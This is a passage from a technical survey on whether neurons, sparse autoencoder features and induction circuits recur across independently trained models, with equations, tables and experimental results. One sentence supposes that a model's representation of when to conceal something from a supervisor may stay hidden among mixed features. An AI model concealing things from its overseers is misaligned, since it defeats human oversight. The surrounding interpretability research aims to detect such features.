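| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 97 | 5,192 | 3,186 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 106 | 9,770 | 5,154 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

After about 50 billion tokens, the counts hardly changed with further training, and the exponent stayed at 0.68 or 0.69. Earlier, the exponent was briefly above 1, and the two largest models had far more matches after 2 billion tokens than at the end of training. The power law therefore describes networks that have trained for a while.

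This is the cleanest evidence that size itself reduces the share, because the training data and procedure were the same at every size. But the experiment covers only small models, and it can't show whether width or depth is responsible, because larger Pythia models are generally both wider and deeper.

### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law as a result of superposition. A network has too few neurons to give every feature its own, so it dedicates a neuron to each of the most important features and mixes the rest together. The most important features will be the same in two networks, but each network will mix the others differently, so only the neurons devoted to a single feature will match.

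The model ranks features by importance, which reflects how much each helps the network reduce its error. The feature at rank $r$ has importance

$$w_r \propto r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1.$$

Its isolation, $s_r$, is a ratio measured in the neuron that represents it most cleanly. It equals the part of that neuron's variance that comes from the feature, divided by the part that comes from everything else. If $s_r = 3$, the feature accounts for three quarters of the variance. The network then chooses the isolation of every feature so as to

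$$\text{maximise } \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N.$$

Because of the logarithm, reducing a feature's noise helps much more when the feature is very noisy than when it is already clean. Under the constraint, the total isolation available grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be equally valuable for every feature that receives any. The value of a little more is $w_r/(1+s_r)$, and setting this equal to a constant gives

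$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0,$$

and zero for all features beyond the cutoff $r_0$. Adding up the isolation over all features gives a total roughly proportional to $r_0^{\beta}$. Since this total must equal $\kappa N$, the cutoff grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. So does the number of features isolated enough to produce a match, which gives the power law with $\alpha = 1/\beta$.

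For example, with $\beta = 2$ and $r_0 = 100$, the feature at rank 10 has an isolation of 99, the one at rank 50 has exactly 3, and the one at rank 90 has only 0.23. If two neurons match when their feature has an isolation of at least 3, the first 50 features produce matches. With four times as many neurons, the cutoff doubles to about 200 and the first 100 features produce matches, so the number of shared neurons doubles while the fraction of all neurons that are shared halves.

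Isolation also determines how similar the two neurons are. If a feature has isolation $s$ in both networks and everything mixed with it is unrelated, the correlation between its neurons is $s/(1+s)$. This correlation is 0.99 for the feature at rank 10, 0.75 at rank 50 and 0.19 at rank 90.

The observed exponents correspond to values of $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. But Dravid and colleagues did not measure the importance of real features, and a suitable $\beta$ could produce any exponent below 1, so the power law is weak evidence for this explanation. They also recovered the predicted exponents from simulated activations, but they had built the predicted isolation into those activations. This shows that the matching rule works if the theory is right, but not that gradient descent allocates capacity in this way.

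The theory's second prediction is a better test. Shared neurons should become more selective as models grow, while the rest become more mixed on average. This follows from the example, where the larger network isolates the feature at rank 10 about four times as well as the smaller one does.

### Shared neurons become more selective

There is no agreed test for whether a neuron responds to one coherent thing, so Dravid and colleagues used several indirect measures. For language models, they compared each neuron's output weights with every token in the vocabulary, which gave a score for each token. If a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and hardly affects the rest, its scores have high kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a distribution has a few extreme values. The average kurtosis of shared neurons rose with model size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5. It stayed much lower for the other neurons,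 and in Pythia it was near zero, the value for a bell curve.

For vision models, they showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron, with heat maps of where the neuron was active, and asked whether a single visual feature explained all 20. As models grew, GPT-5.4 answered yes more often for shared neurons and less often for others. To test GPT-5.4's reliability, they had it predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They ran this test only on neurons from one small OpenCLIP model, so it does not show whether GPT-5.4 is equally reliable for models of every size.

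These findings support the capacity model, though the measures are not fully independent of the matching rule. A neuron that activates rarely but strongly can correlate highly with another neuron because of a few shared peaks, and it is also likely to look selective. This could explain some of the gap between shared and other neurons, but it doesn't readily explain why the gap widens with model size.

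The result also helps explain why *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which tested individual units with human participants, found that larger models and datasets did not make the units easier to interpret. If only a small and shrinking share of neurons becomes clearer, a study of typical neurons would miss the improvement.

Shared neurons also became more specialised as models grew. In small Pythia models, the passages that most activated them came from a broad range of documents. In larger ones, code and mathematics were increasingly over-represented, although all sizes had trained on the same mixture of text. Randomly chosen unmatched neurons showed no such shift. The capacity model also predicts this specialisation, because less common features get their own neurons only when there is more capacity.

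One such neuron detects JavaScript very well. Dravid and colleagues picked it from Pythia-6.9B using general text, then ranked functions in a separate collection of code in six programming languages by the neuron's average activation. They kept the highest-ranked functions, up to the amount of JavaScript in the collection. They scored this set by F1, which is high only if the selection contains most of the JavaScript and little else. They also trained GPT2-1.5B further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript, where lower is better.

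| Selection method | F1 | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unmatched JavaScript neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Shared JavaScript neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True JavaScript labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

Perplexity was 6.73 before the extra training, so even random code brought most of the improvement. The neuron's selection of code is more impressive. It matched the F1 of 0.98 achieved by prompting Pythia-6.9B to name each function's language, and it was twice as fast because it sits halfway through the model and the later layers don't have to run. This compares only one shared neuron with one unmatched neuron, so it shows how selective a shared neuron can be but not how selective they usually are.

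If important features get their own neurons, removing those neurons should also harm a model more than removing others. Dravid and colleagues set the 2,672 shared neurons in Pythia-160M to zero, and its predictions became much worse than when they removed the same number of other neurons from the same layers. Nandan and colleagues report that removing the roughly 5% of neurons in GPT2-small that were universal changed its predictions substantially, while removing all the others had little effect. This second result needs replication, because it would be surprising if a model could do without about 95% of its MLP neurons. Both experiments used small models, where shared neurons make up a larger part of the network.

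### Could common data and architecture explain the matches?

Architecture alone can't explain why neurons match across independently trained models, because untrained networks have the same architecture but few matches. The two seeds of Pythia-410M had 106 matched pairs of neurons before training and 5,178 afterwards. Not every measure of similarity rises with training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared whole representations and found a higher similarity score for untrained language models (0.864) than for trained ones (0.612).

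Architecture can still influence what training produces. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) points out that applying a layer's nonlinear function to each neuron separately encourages features to line up with single neurons. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this with activation functions that favour other directions. After training, the activations clustered around those directions instead of the neuron directions.

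The residual stream is a natural comparison for neurons, because transformers apply no activation function to its individual coordinates. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched these coordinates between Pythia-160M and a range of other language models. The average correlation was 0.27, and it fell only to 0.25 when they randomly rotated one model's space. The best rotation they could find gave much higher correlations, so most of what the models shared did not lie along single coordinates. The original coordinates' small advantage over random rotations was close to zero before training and grew during it, possibly because the Adam optimiser adjusts each weight separately.

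Shared neurons are therefore real structures, but the features they represent line up with neurons, rather than with other directions, partly because of the kind of activation function that almost all current networks use. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes shared axes to the constraints of the task. The two explanations are compatible, since the task could determine which features networks learn while the activation function encourages them to put each feature in its own neuron.

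The exact training data seem to matter less. Two Pythia-160M models trained from different seeds have 3,156 matches. Pythia-160M and GPT2-small, which were trained on different text collections, have 2,672, only about 15% fewer. In image networks, *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that single neurons aligned better than rotated ones, even when the networks had different architectures or were trained on different sets of photographs.

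But both language models learned largely from English web text, so a shared neuron could reflect how people write on the web more than anything general about language. Universality predicts that networks learn the regularities they encounter, so this dependence on the data would not make the matches an artefact, but it would limit how far the finding generalises. Researchers could measure the dependence by training the same architecture on datasets with little overlap in subject matter, then counting matching neurons on a common test set.

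Most neurons do not match between independently trained models, even when the models share the same data and architecture. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) found that wide image networks trained from different seeds do not learn the same set of neurons. The networks were much more similar when they had identical early layers that were kept fixed during training, so small differences near the input may lead to different sets of neurons in later layers.

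DINOv3 is a known exception to the power law. Its predecessor, DINOv2, followed the law, but in DINOv3 the number of matches did not rise steadily with model size. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps some statistics of its internal representations close to their values from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how features are arranged among neurons. If so, a single change to the training objective can stop the power law from holding, even in a network that still learns to recognise images well.

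### More shared neurons, but a smaller share

The growing number of shared neurons is good news for interpretability. Researchers can find these neurons without deciding in advance what to look for, and the neurons tend to be easier to understand in larger models. A catalogue of them could partly carry over from one model to the next, which somewhat supports strong universality at the level of single neurons.

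The falling share limits what such a catalogue can explain, and if the trend continues, neuron matching will miss a growing part of each new model. Different models may still share some of what it misses, because networks can spread the same features across their neurons in different ways. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) found this in toy models. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover such features.

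The features that matter for safety may be among the last to get their own neurons. In the capacity model, a feature's rank depends on how much it helps reduce the network's training error, regardless of its importance to people. JavaScript is common in training data, and a detector for it helps predict code. A representation of when to conceal something from a supervisor might be used far less often, so even a large model could leave it mixed with many other features.

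## Sparse autoencoder features across models and random seeds

To match features that are spread over many neurons, researchers look for directions in each model's activation space, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and then match those directions across models. This adds a risk that matching neurons directly doesn't have. A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network with its own random seed, so two autoencoders trained on the same model may describe it differently.

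### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder reads the activations at one place in a model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. Its encoder calculates how active each feature in a large dictionary is, and its decoder adds the active features back together:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i e_i.$$

Here $h$ is the list of $d$ activations and $F$ is the number of features, usually many times $d$. The number $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and the vector $e_i$, with its length fixed at 1, is the feature's direction. In the original design, the function $\sigma$ is a ReLU, and training minimises

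$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total strength of the active features, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few at a time. Without it, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could rebuild the same activations in infinitely many ways. A newer design, TopK, drops the second term and instead keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

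Researchers can compare features from two autoencoders trained on the same model by measuring the cosine of the angle between their directions. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones, and most studies count 0.7 or more as a match. This doesn't work across models, whose activation spaces may not have the same number of dimensions. Researchers instead run the same text through both models and correlate how strongly the features activate, as they do for neurons. They can also compare the overall arrangement of features by checking whether features that are close together in one model have matches that are close together in the other.

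### A transformer and a Mamba model

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared the transformer Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features after every layer of both models. They then ran a million tokens through the models and found, for each Pythia feature, the most strongly correlated feature in any layer of Mamba.

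Each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any Mamba feature averaged 0.74, and it exceeded 0.95 for more than 30% of Pythia's features. Single neurons in the two models showed almost no similarity. The average was 0.76 when Wang and colleagues replaced Mamba with another Pythia model trained from a different seed, and 0.81 when they kept the same Pythia model and changed only the autoencoders' seed.

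These comparisons suggest that most of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders and very little from the change of architecture. Changing only the autoencoders' seed leaves the average 0.19 short of a perfect match. Changing the model's seed lowers the average by another 0.05, and changing its architecture lowers it by another 0.02.

The best-matched pairs, with correlations near 1, were also the simplest features and mostly responded to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word prefix. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, partly because two features can respond to the same theme but differ in how strongly they respond to each example. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear interpretation. Both models were trained on the same text and split it into the same tokens, which makes it easy for them to learn the same single-token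 features.

Matching features tended to be at about the same relative depth. Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24, and a feature in Pythia's layer $l$ usually matched one near layer $2l$ in Mamba.

Wang and colleagues also compared the two models' circuits for induction, in which a model that has read A B and then sees A again predicts B. In a transformer, one attention head stores information about A at B's position, and a second head finds it there when A reappears. The researchers replaced activations along chosen paths in Mamba and found that layer 17 is mainly responsible for induction. A component that mixes neighbouring tokens combines A with B, and the model stores the result in its running state. It does this one token late, at the position after B, and the researchers don't know why. Both models store the pair and look it up later, but with different components and timing, as weak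 universality predicts.

### Comparing whole feature spaces

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether features have the same arrangement in different models even if their directions differ. They paired features by correlation and removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs whose top tokens had no word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. They scored the remaining pairs with two measures. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds linear combinations of coordinates in the two spaces that vary together across the pairs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how closely the distances between features in one model match the distances between their partners.

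Middle layers were the most similar. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the same features at random. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. SVCCA can stretch each space to improve the fit and RSA cannot, so the gap between the scores means that the models share a good deal of structure but the distances between features agree only loosely. Features for related words were also similar across models. In Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, 24 pairs of features for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings.

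These scores cover only the minority of features that passed the filters. Filtering removed 70% to 90% of the pairs in most comparisons and raised the scores considerably. The comparison with random pairings shows that the remaining pairs match better than chance, but it doesn't cover the discarded features.

*Features of SAEs are universal*, a 2026 forum post by an independent researcher that accompanies *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tests how much rotation matters between seeds. The researcher applied one Pythia-70m model's autoencoder to the activations of models trained from other seeds. In most layers, the reconstruction was worse than guessing the average activation. After the best rotation, the reconstruction captured 85% to 99% of the variance.

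The result is preliminary, since it comes from one author's work on a toy model and nine small Pythia models. The post also reports that the autoencoders' directions matched at a cosine above 0.9 before any rotation, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that the models' spaces differ by a random rotation. Among 16,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, even the closest match to a given direction would have a cosine of only about 0.2. The directions might have matched because the autoencoders started from the same random weights and stayed close to them, but the post does not establish this.

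### The same model, different dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (first released in 2025), Paulo and Belrose (2026) isolated the effect of the autoencoder's seed. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on the output of one MLP block in Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. They then paired the two autoencoders' features one-to-one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7.

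Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same Pythia block with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The share of features without a counterpart fell slowly as more seeds were added. With nine autoencoders on the Pythia block, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were interpretable, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features an autoencoder learns are a useful way to break down a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

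The overlap between features from different seeds depends heavily on the autoencoder's design and training. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more features active at once, and rose with longer training. ReLU autoencoders, like those Wang and colleagues used, had more overlap across seeds than TopK ones. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which only 1.1% to 3.9% of features in TopK dictionaries had a unique close match in another seed's dictionary.

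Adding a slight penalty on large weights during training can also raise the agreement. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tested this on TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M. Among features still in use after training, the shared fraction rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in one autoencoder trained with the penalty, only 1,699 of 16,384 features remained in use, so the number of shared features rose much less, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from shrinking the dictionary to a suitable size.

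### Ninety-six autoencoders on GPT-2

With only two seeds, researchers can't distinguish a feature that usually reappears from one that reappeared by luck. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, of which 64 were active at a time, and all used the same data in the same order. The researchers took one autoencoder as the reference and estimated each feature's reappearance probability from the other 95:

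$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other dictionaries with a feature at cosine} \ge 0.7 \text{ to } e_i}{95}.$$

The average was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their tables, 45% to 52% of features were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable, so around 40% were neither.

A language model wrote short explanations of what activated each feature. Unstable features often responded to fragments of spelling, such as words starting with "Tor", while stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could classify features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy using only the explanations.

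To measure how much each group matters, Gerasimov and colleagues ran a masking experiment in which they removed either some stable features or four times as many unstable ones from the reconstruction. They removed more unstable features because these are active less often (at 0.18% of positions on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features). Removing the unstable features barely changed the reconstruction, while removing the stable ones damaged it substantially. The same happened to GPT-2's predictions when the researchers put the altered reconstructions back into the model. The factor of four more than made up for the difference in frequency, so unstable features matter less even allowing for how rarely they are active.

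But both measures are averages over ordinary text. A feature that is active once in 10,000 tokens can hardly change an average, even if it matters a great deal on that token. The experiment shows that autoencoders with different seeds have in common most of what GPT-2 needs for its usual predictions, but not that researchers can ignore every unstable feature.

Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether unstable features were random noise. They found that one autoencoder's unstable features lie mostly in a particular subspace (a flat region with fewer dimensions than the whole space). The same subspace describes the unstable features of the other autoencoders almost as well. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked about equally well on another. When they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, by contrast, few features were stable.

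The unstable features' subspace is large, though, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, or about 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The same number of stable features has an effective dimension of about 620. Even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture 60% of a typical vector's squared length, so the classifier's success is better evidence than overlap alone that the unstable features occupy a distinctive region.

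### Two dictionaries for one plane

Unstable features can span the same subspace in every training run because of basis ambiguity, which means that several sets of directions may describe the subspace equally well. Suppose a model's activations are spread evenly around a circle in a plane, and an autoencoder has three features to represent them. One autoencoder might learn directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another might learn directions at 60°, 180° and 300°.

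The first dictionary rebuilds the point at 30° from its features at 0° and 120°, with strengths of 1.15 and 0.58. The second uses its features at 60° and 300°, with the same strengths. Both reconstructions are perfect. Over the whole circle, the two dictionaries do equally well on the training objective, so only the random starting weights determine which one training produces. Yet each direction in one dictionary is 60° from its nearest neighbour in the other, a cosine of 0.5, so by the usual test they share no features, although they describe the same plane.

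The ambiguity disappears if the activations lie only at 0°, 120° and 240°. The first dictionary then needs only one feature to represent each activation, while the second still needs two, so training that rewards using few features favours the first. An unstable feature may therefore be a sign that the model stores something continuous or packs many features into few dimensions.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the second possibility on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding can cause instability, though the researchers acknowledge it doesn't prove that crowding causes all the instability in GPT-2.

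Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue instead that single features are real and recoverable. They assume that a model builds every representation from a fixed set of "atomic" features, with only a few active at once. They prove that, under certain conditions, a small dictionary with the right number of active features will approximately recover the most common atomic features, and that larger dictionaries will add rarer ones. Features in a small dictionary should then persist in all larger ones, whereas earlier studies found that broad features "split" into narrower ones as dictionaries grow.

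The theory was tested on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,000 features had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,000. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across dictionaries trained on different kinds of text. As the theory predicts, some broad features disappeared in larger dictionaries and returned in still larger ones.

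These results are compatible with basis ambiguity. The theory requires, among other conditions, that small groups of features point in sufficiently independent directions, which three features in one plane cannot do. Single features can therefore be recoverable where their directions are well apart, but only the subspace is recoverable where the directions are crowded together. The theory also fits the finding that stable features tend to be more common.

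### Whether matched features do the same thing

Two features can point in the same direction and still be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing matched features changes a model's output in similar ways. The study used the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five autoencoders in each of three settings. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match from another seed's autoencoder, and compared the two changes in output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

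Of the pairs, 12% passed in DINOv2's layer 6, 41% in SigLIP's layer 11, and 70% in DINOv2's layer 11 with a dictionary half as large. None passed when Li shuffled the matches. The low figures partly reflect poor matches, because every feature had to have a partner. But even among pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7, between 11% and 41% failed. Some features that other studies count as shared would therefore not be interchangeable in an experiment. Comparing what the two features add to the layer's activations, which takes account of when they are active, was a better predictor of whether a pair passed than comparing their directions.

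Li also tried to reproduce the effect of removing a feature by using a weighted combination of all the features in the other dictionary, but this hardly helped when the original match was poor. The reason may be the same as in the example of the plane, where the feature at 0° is active over a different range of angles from any feature in the second dictionary, so no fixed combination of those features can replace it. Two dictionaries can span the same subspace and still divide up the inputs differently, so a reproducible subspace doesn't give researchers reproducible parts for a circuit.

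A good reconstruction does not guarantee reproducible features either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of activations and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with 5 million tokens. But for a variant of TopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that strictly matched the reference was only 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million.

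The runs used different data and did not test the effect of different seeds. Two of the three matched pairs the paper gives as examples have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the autoencoders started from the same random weights. If so, autoencoders with different seeds might agree even less. More data doesn't entirely remove the problem. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% as training increased to 10 billion tokens.

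The design of the autoencoder involves a similar trade-off. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that a ReLU autoencoder with about 62 active features had almost no unstable features but captured only 83% of the variance in the activations, while a TopK autoencoder with 64 active features captured 89%. They avoided the trade-off by pooling features from many seeds, building a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones and training it briefly. This dictionary reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. Before relying on a particular feature, researchers can train a few more autoencoders from different seeds and check whether it reappears.

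### What changes with the size of the model

Paulo and Belrose found that larger models shared fewer features between seeds, but they also gave larger models larger dictionaries, which reduce the overlap even when model size doesn't change. Gerasimov and colleagues kept the dictionary size fixed and found that larger models shared more features. The table averages their results over the three layers they tested in each model.

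| Model | Stable (16,384 features) | Unstable (16,384 features) | Stable (65,536 features) | Unstable (65,536 features) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 11% | 42% | 6% |
| Pythia-160M | 47% | 9% | 47% | 21% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 63% | 2% | 53% | 2% |

Gemma is more stable than GPT-2 even when its dictionary is larger relative to the model. Gemma's dictionary of 65,536 features has 28 for each model dimension, while GPT-2's dictionary of 16,384 has 21. Using the same dictionary size for both might make Gemma look more stable, because a fixed dictionary is smaller relative to a larger model. With 16,384 features, Gemma has only 7 for each dimension.

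This is encouraging but weak evidence that features become more reproducible as models grow. Gemma is the only larger model in the comparison, and it also differs from the others in training data and design. The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of model. In GPT-2 with the smaller dictionary, the share of unstable features fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. The share also changed with dictionary size, rising from 10% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia when the dictionary doubled from 32,768 to 65,536 features.

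The cross-model studies provide little evidence about how model size affects shared features. Lan and colleagues compared Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and found that some of the arrangement of features survives an increase in size, but they didn't establish whether the shared part grows or shrinks. None of these studies compares autoencoders trained with different seeds on a language model with more than about 8 billion parameters. Researchers can't easily make that comparison with published autoencoders, because developers often release only one seed. According to Paulo and Belrose, every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, used the same seed.

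## Circuits compared across model families and sizes

Two models can have the same features but connect them differently, so researchers have to compare circuits to find out whether the models carry out the same computation. The best-known candidate for a universal circuit is the induction circuit. Wang and colleagues found a version of it even in Mamba.

### How an induction head works

At each position in a text, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the current token and the earlier ones, and copies information from them in proportion to the weights. Take the text "Ada Lovelace wrote that Ada", and treat each word as one token. An induction circuit predicts "Lovelace" in two steps:

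1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Lovelace" attends to the token before it and records that this position follows "Ada".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Ada" looks for a position whose record matches the current token. It finds "Lovelace", attends to it and raises its score as the next token.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that nothing connects "Lovelace" with the second "Ada" until the first step is complete, so the circuit needs two layers.

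To find induction heads, researchers give a model $s$ random tokens followed by the same tokens again, so that knowledge of language is no help. When the model reads token $i$ for the second time, an induction head should attend to token $i+1$ in the first copy. A head's score is the average weight it puts there:

$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1},$$

where $A_{p,q}$ is the attention weight from position $p$ to position $q$. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best head in each of eight small models scored between 0.87 and 0.98, while a random head would score about 0.01.

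The score measures where a head attends, but not whether the model depends on it. In the same eight models, ablating only the top induction head clearly reduced copying in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but had a weak or insignificant effect in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP block in the same layer did at least comparable damage. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) instead ablated groups of three or four induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which splits its layers into experts. All three models needed these heads to copy random sequences. The evidence from OLMoE is the weakest, because its accuracy was only 4.8% before ablation, and removing random heads from the same layers also lowered it to 1.3%.

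### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without a change to its weights. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are the main mechanism behind it. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with one to three layers, this gap appeared during training at about the same time as induction heads, and removing the heads reduced it.

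*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested few-shot learning in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model received ten worked examples of a task and had to give the next answer. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts. If this made the right answer much more likely, the head was carrying information about the task.

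Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct, but their scores are correlated, so removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that carry task information. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations while sparing the top 2% of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then harmed few-shot learning about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still caused substantial harm, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had similar effects.

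The overlap between the two kinds of head may explain some contrary evidence. According to *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), Crosbie and Shutova found that removing a few strong induction heads cut the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. Yin and Steinhardt argue that earlier ablations of this kind did not separate the two kinds of head. The choice of measure matters even more. On Olsson's measure, induction heads had a larger effect than the other kind in models with at least 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew.

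A structure can persist as models grow while its role changes. Induction scores were similar from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, but induction heads contributed less to few-shot learning in the larger models. A researcher who studied only the smallest model would correctly predict that the largest has induction heads, but would be wrong about how removing them affects few-shot learning.

More recent work supports the importance of function-vector heads at 3 billion parameters, but also shows that the balance between them and induction heads depends on how the model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One had 36 separate layers from the start. Another grew from four layers to 36 by repeatedly copying a block of four. The third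 ran one block of eight layers twice, which gave it the same effective depth with fewer parameters. Function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot learning in all three, but the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did.

### What makes induction heads form

Induction heads might recur because text is full of repetition, and copying helps predict it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by changing the training objective. They trained one model with a billion parameters as usual. For another, they ignored prediction errors on the 31.7% of tokens that an induction circuit could have predicted correctly. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model continued random repeated sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, and the altered model only 13.3%. A control that ignored the same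 number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, so having less training signal can't explain the difference.

The altered model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, but it still formed function-vector heads and could learn from examples. Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, where copying alone cannot produce the answer. The altered model averaged 19.5% accuracy and the ordinary one 20.6%. When the examples never contained the correct answer, the altered model did better, scoring 22.1% against 15.1%.

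This last result bears on a conjecture by Yin and Steinhardt. They noticed that many function-vector heads behave like induction heads early in training, and suggested that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex function-vector one. Şahin and colleagues' experiment shows that few-shot learning does not need the usual sudden rise of strong induction heads. Weak ones may still be enough, since some copying ability remained.

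The number of induction heads in a model can also reflect how developers built it. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models with 1.7 billion parameters a component dedicated to copying. These models copied better than ordinary ones but had 4 induction heads, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15. In Kapl and colleagues' grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network, because the growing procedure had copied those two heads.

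Induction heads thus form when the training text is repetitive and the architecture has no easier way to copy. Nearly all ordinary language models meet both conditions, so there is good reason to expect induction heads in future ordinary transformers. There is less reason to expect them in a model with a built-in copying mechanism, even if it behaves in much the same way.

### Previous-token attention across seeds and sizes

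If induction heads recur across models, the previous-token heads that supply their first step should too. Sean Trott tested this in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* on Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine seeds of each size. He ran English stories through 16 snapshots from each training run and calculated each head's average attention to the previous token.

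The highest value in each model rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge at around the same step in Pythia models, as one would expect if the two kinds of head form one circuit. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variation. Training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same model size, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly, so the common timing is more informative than the correlations. But the models shared their training data and much of their training procedure, which may have determined when the rise occurred.

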